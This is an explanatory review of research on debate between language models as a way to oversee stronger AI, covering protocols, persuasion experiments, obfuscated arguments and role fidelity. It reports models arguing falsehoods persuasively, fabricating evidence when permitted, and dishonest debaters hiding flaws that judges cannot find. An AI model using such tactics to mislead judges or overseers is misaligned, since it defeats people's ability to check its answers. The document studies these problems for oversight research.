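# Can debate between language models assigned opposing sides reveal the truth?

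## What assigned-side debate is and what it is meant to do

In an assigned-side debate, an experimenter gives two language models the same question and tells each which answer to defend. Neither model may switch sides, and a judge decides between their arguments. The judge can be a person or another model, usually one weaker than the debaters. AI safety researchers study this kind of debate because they expect AI systems to become more capable than the people who check their work. A person who cannot work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two opposing arguments is better.

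*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes the transcript of one such debate. Two copies of a model had read a science-fiction story that the human judge could not see. The question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both answers described her as Eddie's friend and neighbour. In answer A, which was correct, she joins him on a hike to look for uranium, they find none, and they have lunch. In answer B, he spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

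The debate ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Debater A first quoted the lines in which the pair search all morning, give up and eat their sandwiches. Debater B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive, as though he had said it on the hike. In the next round, A replied that the explanation comes later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B responded with another quotation about chain reactions, and by the last round was making the vaguer claim that Eddie talks about isotopes throughout the story. The judge chose A with 85% confidence because the isotope conversation seemed to take place at dinner.

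### Advocates and assessors

Debater B would have argued for the isotope lesson whatever the story contained, because Khan and colleagues assigned it that answer and the goal of persuading the judge. For debates with a questioning judge, they added to the prompt that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". So the judge could learn nothing about Teena from the models' disagreement alone.

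A model that is given the question without a side to defend is an independent assessor, and its conclusion is evidence because it could have reached a different one. If the assessor is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, it is four times as likely to vote for A when A is true as when B is true (0.8 against 0.2). A judge who started at even odds should therefore move to four to one in favor of A after seeing that vote. An advocate assigned to A by a coin toss will argue for A with probability 1 in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the advocate's support for A should not change the judge's odds.

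Instructions fix both advocates' conclusions in advance, so a judge can learn only from the quality of their cases, such as which passages each advocate found and which objections it left unanswered. The question is whether the difference in quality between the two cases depends enough on which side is true that a judge who reads them chooses correctly more often than the same judge would without them.

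A model's *held answer* is the answer it gives when asked for its own view, measured separately from anything it argues. Its *expressed stance* is the position its words support. Debater B's expressed stance was the isotope lesson. Its held answer may well have been the uranium hunt, since it had access to the whole story, but we can't tell from the transcript.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, identified the answer a model already held by asking it each question five times and taking the most common reply. They then reworded the question and discarded any item on which a model's answer changed. They also point out that being assigned the true side is different from believing it. A debater that sincerely believes the false side isn't lying in the ordinary sense, and it might argue as well as its opponent. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate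 Actually Change?*, distinguishes between the agreement a model reports, the agreement its text expresses and any change in its own answer, and warns that none of these alone establishes an underlying belief.

*Sycophancy* means changing an answer to please or agree with someone, without a reason that bears on whether the answer is true. *Persuasion* means moving a judge towards an answer, by good reasons or bad ones. Khan and colleagues measure persuasion as a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a debater's answer. They average it over both assignments so that neither debater benefits from being assigned the easier side. A debater whose average against an opponent exceeds one half is the more persuasive. Calculating a win rate doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can be used on questions nobody can answer, but for the same reason a high win rate doesn't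 prove that a debater is honest.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of assigned-side debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. The paper starts with how people teach machines what they want. For easy tasks, a person can demonstrate the behaviour. For harder ones, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person cannot demonstrate it but can recognise a good attempt. For still harder tasks, a person cannot even tell a good answer from a bad one, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may itself contain a flaw that someone must point out, and continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

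In a debate, two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, having been told, roughly, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains in its chance of winning, the other loses, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistake pass. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. Because the debate is there to supply the training signal, users need only the opening answer once training is over.

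OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, compares the agents to expert witnesses arguing before a jury and illustrates debate with the choice of a holiday destination. Asked for the best one, Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The two strong opponents have picked out the line of argument that decides the question, so the judge only has to follow that line and nobody has to list every consideration for and against each place. Irving and colleagues add that if Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali had already been enough to defeat Alaska.

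"AI safety via debate" depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the hope is that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the premise as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and not others, and later experimenters have tested it.

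"AI safety via debate" also offers a theorem as an analogy. In the theorem, an algorithm H replaces the human judge, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class P. If one agent may submit a piece of evidence x for H to check, H can answer problems in NP, which ask whether there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent may then reply with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts for every possible y. With polynomially many alternating turns and perfect play, H can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

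Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. They repeat the halving until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. A range of 2^300 numbers takes 300 halvings. However, Alice needs to know all those counts, and in general the honest agent in this scheme may have to carry out exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols that reduce this to a polynomial number.

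In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, players choose their own answers, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", they count this as a reason for optimism, since no player has the job of fooling the human. They fixed the sides only in their experiments, where they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. One reason was practical, as two human players might both tell the truth out of habit and leave nothing to test. The other was that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent free to choose would learn it. Assigned-side debate therefore began as a way to test the game in which players choose their own answers, and its results apply to that game only as far as this second argument holds.

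### The choices behind a debate format

Later researchers kept the name "debate" and changed nearly everything else, so a result means little without its format.

Debate experiments differ in how much say the debaters have over their side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both assigned debates and "open" debates, in which one debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly and its opponent defends the other answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the critic more freedom. One model proposes a solution and the critic decides whether to agree with it, which makes the critic "closer to a verifier than an advocate". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead assign a specific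 claim and require every argument to fit a broader stance behind it. They reason that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes its argument having seen only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second speaker also sees the first speaker's argument from the current round, and its own final argument goes unanswered.

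In a hidden-text setting, such as the Teena debate, the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot. The idea goes back to 2018, when few systems could reason better than a person, so Irving and colleagues used extra knowledge as a stand-in for better reasoning. Software usually checks quotations against the document, so a debater can mislead by quoting selectively but cannot pass off an invented quotation as verified. A judge may do well in this setting only because the debaters supplied missing evidence, rather than because they helped with hard reasoning. Kenton and colleagues therefore added mathematics, logic and other tasks in which the judge and debaters see the same material.

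The judge in a debate can be a person or a model, which is a cheaper substitute. Some formats let the judge speak. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either debater in each of three rounds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used human judges, mostly with human debaters, and let the judge decide when to stop. The judge's score was log₂ of the probability they placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge placed on that debater's own answer, whether or not it was true. The truth could therefore affect a debater's score only through the judge.

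| Study | Year | Who picks the sides | Turns | What the judge sees | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | Experimenter | Simultaneous openings, then in turn | Excerpts from a hidden story | Human |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | Experimenter | Simultaneous | Quotations from a hidden story | Human or model |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | Experimenter, or one debater | Mostly simultaneous | Hidden article or shared material, by task | Model |
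| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Experimenter | Simultaneous | No hidden text | Human or model |
| Elasky and colleagues | 2026 | Both debaters | Simultaneous speeches | The full problem and proposed answer | Model |

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out what the second debater contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, a setup introduced by Michael and colleagues in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right 50% of the time. The consultant also gets twice a debater's word allowance, so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate.

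Consultancy is modelled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a system's outputs and the system is trained to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the system learns to sound truthful. Consultancy is a deliberate worst case of this problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, though an ordinary chatbot is not told to defend the wrong answer on half the questions.

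The main complaint against the baseline concerns that last difference. Kenton and colleagues concede that the coin toss probably makes consultancy easy to beat, and Elasky and colleagues object that it can force a consultant to defend something it would never endorse. Both therefore use *open consultancy*, where the consultant argues for its own answer. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a tougher test, at least when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. If debate beats consultancy but not the unaided judge, the result shows only that two advocates harm the judge's accuracy less than one does.

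### Judged debate and peer debate

A separate line of research uses "debate" to mean peer debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually without a judge. An early example, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), aimed to get better answers from the group. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains models for this kind of exchange. It explicitly sets aside debate between adversaries before a judge, and does not claim that its agents argue or persuade.

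Findings about peer debate mostly don't apply to assigned-side debate, or the reverse, though people often cite them as if they did. Peer debate is meant to let models change their answers, which the rules of assigned-side debate forbid. Peer debate is also open to *conformity*, where a model adopts an answer because other models hold it, whatever their reasons. Two advocates who may not switch sides cannot converge in that way, however weak their arguments. If five peers talk each other into a mistake, that shows how models revise their answers under social pressure, but not whether a judge reading two fixed cases would have made the same mistake.

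## How advocates who were told what to argue could still reveal the truth

An advocate's support for its assigned answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the judge would see it whether the answer was true or false. But if some of the arguments are easier to find when answer A is true, reading them should change the judge's odds.

A judge can learn from independent assessors' votes before reading any arguments. Suppose two models each answer a two-choice question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. They disagree on the other 32%, where a judge who trusts them equally stays at even odds. Assigned advocates disagree on every question, so the judge learns nothing from counting their votes.

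In practice, models' mistakes are not unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. If two models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The average correlation ρ was 0.25 for the models' written verdicts. One method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations instead gave 0.36 for two models of the same family. For two assessors who are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.36 raises the share of questions that both get wrong from 4% to almost 10%, and lowers the chance that they are right when they agree from 94% to about 88%. Mixing model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only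 from 9.8% to 8.9%, and by another method it rose slightly.

Better assessors may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. In one dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that confident errors recur across providers more often than expected by chance.

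Two assessors can make the same mistake, which is a good reason to assign sides. When they do, neither objects and the judge sees only agreement. An advocate told to defend the other answer will object anyway. In the example above, the judge would then hear a case for the truth on the one question in ten that both assessors would have got wrong. This helps only if the judge can recognise it as the better case.

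### A model of the judge's choice

How often the judge recognises the true answer depends on the *truth advantage*, which is how much more persuasive a case for a true claim is than an equally skilled case for a false one. A toy model with illustrative numbers makes this relationship exact. Suppose each case seems to the judge to have a certain strength, which varies for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a well-chosen example. Strength is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its average is d units higher for true answers than for false ones.

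If the two strengths vary independently, the difference between them is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. A judge who picks the stronger case is therefore right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The judge is right half the time when d is 0, about 64% of the time when d is 0.5, and about 76% of the time when d is 1. The judge would need a d of about 1.2 to match one assessor who is right 80% of the time. If false cases are stronger on average, d is negative and the judge does worse than chance. For example, the judge is right 36% of the time when d is −0.5.

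A judge who knew that d was negative could pick the weaker case, but the judge usually doesn't know, and d can vary between kinds of question. If d is 1 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the judge is right 76% of the time on the first half and 24% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. So an average truth advantage near zero is compatible with debates that are very helpful on some kinds of question and very harmful on others.

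The model also shows how much the second advocate helps. A judge who hears only one case, which is true half the time, has to decide whether it is strong enough to believe. The best cut-off is midway between the two averages and gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2), or about 69% when d is 1. Hearing both cases raises this to 76%, and the judge no longer needs to know the cut-off. If d is 0, accuracy is 50% with one advocate or two.

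### Does the truth persuade better?

Debate could favor the truth because a true claim should have more and better evidence behind it, and someone defending a false one may run into contradictions. But an advocate who is willing to lie can use whatever argument sounds best. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the true side has an advantage. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

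In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference easily explained by chance. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. In the first study, however, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. Of these, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

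The same participants rated the strength of the model's arguments, which is close to what d stands for. On a five-point scale, the cases for conspiracy theories averaged 4.11 and the cases against them 3.84, a gap of a third of a standard deviation in favor of the false side. Under the formula, a judge would then be right 41% of the time. But this comparison is unfair to the true side, because participants had picked theories they half believed, so the model was contradicting them when it argued against those theories.

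In the pooled conversations from all four studies where the model followed its instructions, the cases against the theories scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on a broader rating that included argument strength. That difference would give 56%.

The last study gave four then-frontier models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people 23 points towards a theory when promoting it and 17 points away when arguing against it. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 16 and 25, and Grok 4 was roughly equally persuasive in both directions. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. Making more false claims did not go with more persuasion. Of the checked claims for conspiracy theories, 89% of Gemini's were false, against 41% of Claude's, yet Claude moved people further towards them. "No consistent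 truth advantage" seems the right reading, because the more persuasive side varied by model.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at persuading quiz-takers than people who had incentives to persuade, whether it argued for correct or incorrect answers. It raised quiz-takers' accuracy in the first case and lowered it in the second.

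### What a rule against false statements does

In their third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of its cases against conspiracy theories stayed about the same, at 11 points, while the effect of its cases for them fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points.

Part of that drop came from the model abandoning its side. In about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and belief fell by 14 points in those. A model in an assigned-side debate isn't allowed to do this, so the conversations where it argued as instructed are the better guide. In those, promotion kept 64% of the effect it had without the rule. Among conversations in which the model would have complied with either instruction, the truth had a small but real advantage of about 3 points on the 100-point scale.

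The rule still allows *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. A model can pick out suggestive facts, omit context, or place two true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. Debater B did much the same in the Teena debate when it used genuine quotations from the wrong scene, and an opponent had to point that out.

*Just the Facts* (2026) helps explain why accuracy matters. Its experiment varied how an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Only instructing the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Roughly halving the length of the conversation made no credible difference, nor did telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them. If evidence is what persuades people, it favors a true case only when they can tell real evidence from fake. Costello and colleagues argue that people mostly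 can't do this during a conversation.

### Assistants that were wrong every time

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test, because people have feelings about them and may have heard the arguments before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with definite answers, mostly in physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was a language model in most conversations. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. Some participants got a model that defended the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others got one that defended a wrong answer each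 time.

People who never learned the correct answers did not become wary of an assistant that had argued for wrong ones. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. It talked 48% of people out of the right answer when it had argued for wrong answers in the first four conversations, and 38% when it had argued for right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

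The results on whether true answers have an advantage vary a lot by condition. The percentages in the first two columns below come from Jones and colleagues and count only conversations in which the participant initially disagreed. The last two columns are a rough conversion into the toy model. The conversion assumes that a listener switches whenever a case exceeds some fixed strength, and that this threshold is the same for true and false cases.

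| Condition | Persuaded of a true answer | Persuaded of a false answer | Implied d | Implied accuracy with two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, last question, low starting confidence | 76% | 82% | −0.2 | 44% |
| Experiment 3, conversations without feedback | 81% | 48% | 0.9 | 74% |
| Experiment 3, bare hints without feedback | 25% | 32% | −0.2 | 44% |
| Experiment 4, human persuaders | 65% | 33% | 0.8 | 72% |
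| Experiment 4, GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.4 | 62% |
| All experiments, language models, first and last questions | 81% | 71% | 0.3 | 59% |

The comparison with bare hints is the most encouraging for debate. A hint was one message that named an answer without giving reasons. Hints had no truth advantage, while conversations about the same kind of question had a large one. So something about giving reasons, and letting people question them, separated the true answers from the false ones, and not just their initial plausibility. However, the assistants defending true answers in this comparison were the ones with perfect records. Without feedback, though, a good record made no difference on the last question.

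The results on confidence are less encouraging. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from people whose first answer was right. Their predicted chance of giving in fell from 82% to 60% as confidence rose, while for people whose first answer was wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%.

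Much of the advantage therefore came from listeners who already knew the answer and wouldn't give it up. This breaks the assumption behind the table's last two columns, since people hearing a false case had more reason to resist than people hearing a true one, so the implied values of d are probably too high. The reliance on prior knowledge is also a problem for the intended use of debate, where the judge can't work out the answer alone and so is more like the 50% group than the 90% group.

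A smaller part of the advantage came from models conceding. They did so in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend the truth. Over half the time, they abandoned the claim that a sourdough starter that doubles every day would reach half its day-ten size on day five (it would do so on day nine). Without the conversations that included concessions, the pooled advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence got slightly stronger.

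### Truth or sincerity?

When a language model argues successfully for the true answer, it is hard to tell whether it was persuasive because the answer is true or because the model already believed it. A capable model usually knows the answers to questions like these, so the true side is also the side it would have chosen. Carro and colleagues found that models are more persuasive when they defend answers they already held. If that explains all of the true side's advantage, debate would fail on the questions that the models get wrong.

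Human persuaders are often wrong, so they can be used to test whether a true claim needs an advocate who believes it. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, some participants argued for randomly assigned sides on questions they had answered earlier. Those arguing for the true answer succeeded 57% of the time if they had first got the question wrong and 55% if they had got it right, so apparently they didn't need to believe the answer to argue for it successfully.

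The results for the last question alone are more lopsided. Persuaders who argued against their own first answer succeeded 74% of the time when defending the truth and 26% when defending a falsehood. Those who defended their own first answer succeeded 56% and 43% of the time. Sincerity helped only the people defending a falsehood, whereas a general benefit should have appeared on both sides. The least successful group had answered correctly and then had to argue for the wrong answer. The most successful group had just made the same mistake as the listener, which may have shown them what needed explaining. These figures come from 123 conversations split four ways, so they are suggestive at best. The persuaders were also people, who may find deliberate deception harder than language models do.

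### What an opponent changes

These experiments were not debates, because each had one persuader and no opponent. A false statement stood unless the listener happened to know better. Language models made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer, and in 7% of those where they defended a right one. In a debate, an opponent who knew the subject could challenge these statements. For instance, the opponent could point out that an adviser had overstated by several times how tall Mount Everest would be if Earth were the size of a billiard ball.

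The listeners also differed from a debate judge because they had already committed to an answer, and the figures in the table come from cases where the persuader tried to change it. The judge in a hidden-text debate starts with little basis for any answer and hears both sides.

In the toy model, a one-sided test measures d before either advocate has replied, whereas a debate judge decides based on d after the replies. The honest advocate can raise d by exposing fabrications, and the dishonest one can lower it by casting doubt on sound evidence. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues assume, the honest advocate's replies should have the larger effect. Results from one-sided persuasion can't show whether they do. The accuracy of judges who have heard both sides is direct evidence, as are the effects of training debaters to be more persuasive.

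The closest thing to a reply in these studies is the correction that Costello and colleagues gave to people who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory. In a second conversation, the model rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first study, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers also told participants that the first conversation had misled them, help that a debate judge doesn't get.

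### Flaws that nobody can find

An opponent must find a flaw before exposing it. The theorem in Irving and colleagues' original proposal assumes optimal play, so in the prime-counting example Bob always knows which half of the range contains Alice's mistake. Real debaters have limited time and computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit those limits.

In 2020, after running debates between people on physics questions, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update*. These are long arguments for a false answer in which both debaters know that some step must be wrong, but neither can work out which. Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for several other tricks. For example, a debater who makes an ambiguous statement and reinterprets it later can be caught if the opponent may question a saved copy of that debater, which doesn't know what has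 been said since. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number built by multiplying two primes that nobody had managed to find. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test that identifies the number as composite, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because being able to do so repeatedly as the range narrowed would let them factor RSA-2048. They can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

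Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool anyone for long. The honest debater could explain that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there is none in the first case than in the second. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and saw no obvious way to distinguish them from honest ones.

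The dishonest debater's strategy doesn't require cryptography. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. They argue that it is true and supports their answer, then repeat the process. Eventually they either end up defending something true or collect enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

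A judge who checks a single step will almost always find it correct, whether it comes from the honest argument or the obfuscated one. The two arguments therefore seem equally strong to the judge, and d falls towards zero even though both debaters know which answer is true. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can only verify arguments that are small enough for a random search to find the flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws. They also believed that no such argument supports many important decisions.

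### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to refute any of them. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and Bob loses the same amount.

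Suppose Alice splits a false argument into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, because she could exploit Bob's uncertainty only if she knew where the flaw was. In the older version of debate, Bob lost because he couldn't locate the flaw.

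This only works if Bob cannot beat honest arguments with the same vague doubts. An honest Alice who knows that every subclaim is true can pick the one Bob doubts most and say that the probability he gave it is too low. Rewards also grow with each level, so her reward when Bob finally has to match a human judgment outweighs any earlier losses.

Alice's argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Bob would therefore have to cast 25% doubt on each favourable study to make the conclusion fail for certain, so ρ is 4. In a proof with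 100 steps that must all hold, 1% doubt about each step is enough if exactly one of them is always wrong. There ρ is 100, and Bob can discredit a correct proof with doubts too small for Alice to gain from.

The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable, then with k levels of splitting she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(k+1), whatever Bob does. It also shows that against any Alice, honest or not, some Bob can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly. This limit doesn't depend on stability, so a false argument can't win by being fragile. But the protocol also rejects true answers for which Alice can only find fragile arguments.

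The guarantee has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. The reward also shrinks quickly with depth. With ρ at 4 and five levels, it takes on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal. The bound on Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so that number has to stay small. Finally, the proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers at every step. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would still have to find him.

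An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. A revision dated July 2026 corrected this. The paper reports no experiments with language models. For mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs for a computer to check. They would keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

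## What a model does when its assigned side conflicts with what it believes

All of these arguments assume that a debater assigned a false answer really tries to defend it. Language models don't always do so, as GPT-5.2 showed when it refused to promote conspiracy theories. If a debater doesn't try, the judge may pick the true answer because it met no real opposition, and the experimenter may credit the debate format for a result that came from the debater's lack of effort.

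*Role fidelity* is how reliably a model's text supports its assigned side. A model can fail openly, by conceding or changing sides, or quietly, by arguing its side less well than it could. Experimenters try to prevent open failures through the prompt. In their 2026 debates, Carro and colleagues told each model to maintain its perspective "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge" and forbade it to concede. Quiet failures are harder to detect, because the experimenter has to know which answer the model believes and then compare how well it argues for and against that answer.

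### A charitable reader that turned critic

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured open failures in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three models read each statement along with a fact-check report, each in a different role. In the usual configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash is the critic, GPT-5.2 is the balanced reader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the charitable reader, which looks for the legitimate point or good intention behind the statement. Each model writes out its reasoning and scores the statement from −2 to +2 on factual quality, respect towards others and emotional appeal. A fixed rule then combines the scores into a grade.

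The test used 30 English and 30 German statements. Some were claims about measurable outcomes, such as that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Others were charged positions on matters such as voter identification. Five runs per statement gave 150 texts for each role in each language. Another model, Mistral Large, classified each text as critical if it was written to undermine the statement's position, charitable if it was written to support it, and balanced if neither.

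Dietrich places the roles on a line, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1, and defines four measures of drift:

- Expected drift distance is the average distance between the assigned role and the role that the classifier saw. It runs from 0 to 2.
- The directional drift index is the same average with the sign kept, so a negative value means drift towards the critical role.
- The role drift index covers only the charitable texts that failed. It is 0.5 if they all became balanced and 1 if they all became critical.
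- Entropy, −Σ p ln p over the shares p of the three classes, measures how varied the results are. It is 0 if every text falls in one class and about 1.10 if the texts are spread evenly.

Under the original prompt, the classifier labelled 69 of Claude's 150 English charitable texts critical, 66 balanced and 15 charitable. The expected drift distance was therefore

(69 × 2 + 66 × 1 + 15 × 0) / 150 = 204/150 = 1.36.

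Claude kept its charitable role in only 10% of texts, compared with 80% for the critic and 89% for the balanced reader. The directional index was −1.36, which is negative because a text cannot drift beyond charitable. The role drift index was 204/(2 × 135), or 0.76, and the entropy was 0.95. Entropy alone would be a poor measure of fidelity, because a model that wrote 150 critical texts would score 0, or perfectly stable, without ever keeping the charitable role.

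Dietrich then revised the charitable prompt to tell the model to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even when the fact-check contradicted the statement. In a separate test with this prompt, Claude kept the role in about 40% of texts, and whether it did depended heavily on the score it gave the statement for factual quality. Gemini showed nearly the reverse pattern in a separate test of the critical role.

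| Model's own score for factual quality | Claude kept the charitable role | Gemini kept the critical role |
|---|---|---|
| +2 (verified) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 22 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 40 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 18 of 35 | 0 of 2 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0 of 71 | 56 of 72 |
| −2 | no texts | 22 of 22 |

Claude was charitable in all 44 texts it scored as factually sound and none of the 71 it scored as distorted. (Another breakdown in the paper lists 75 distorted texts and none scored +2, which matches its overall rate of 39%.) Dietrich concludes that a model's assessment of the facts overrides its role when the two conflict, and that rewording the prompt can't eliminate this.

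### What the failures may really measure

Claude may have been obeying a different instruction. Under the original prompt, "the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence" when it conflicts with the model's training. Dietrich describes the revised prompt as placing the role before this rule, which suggests that the rule remained. The revised prompt also told Claude to acknowledge verified contradictions honestly in its score. Debaters don't usually get such instructions. The charitable role also didn't require Claude to argue that a statement was true. A reader can grant that someone meant well and still explain at length why they are wrong, and a classifier might reasonably label that explanation critical.

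The scores are a bigger problem, because Claude produced them in the same run as the reasoning. If Claude attacks a statement, it will naturally also give it a low score for factual quality. The role called for generous scoring, so a low score was already a sign that Claude had stopped following the role. The 0 out of 71 may therefore show little more than that Claude's scores matched its prose. Showing that false statements cause the failures would require scores from a separate source.

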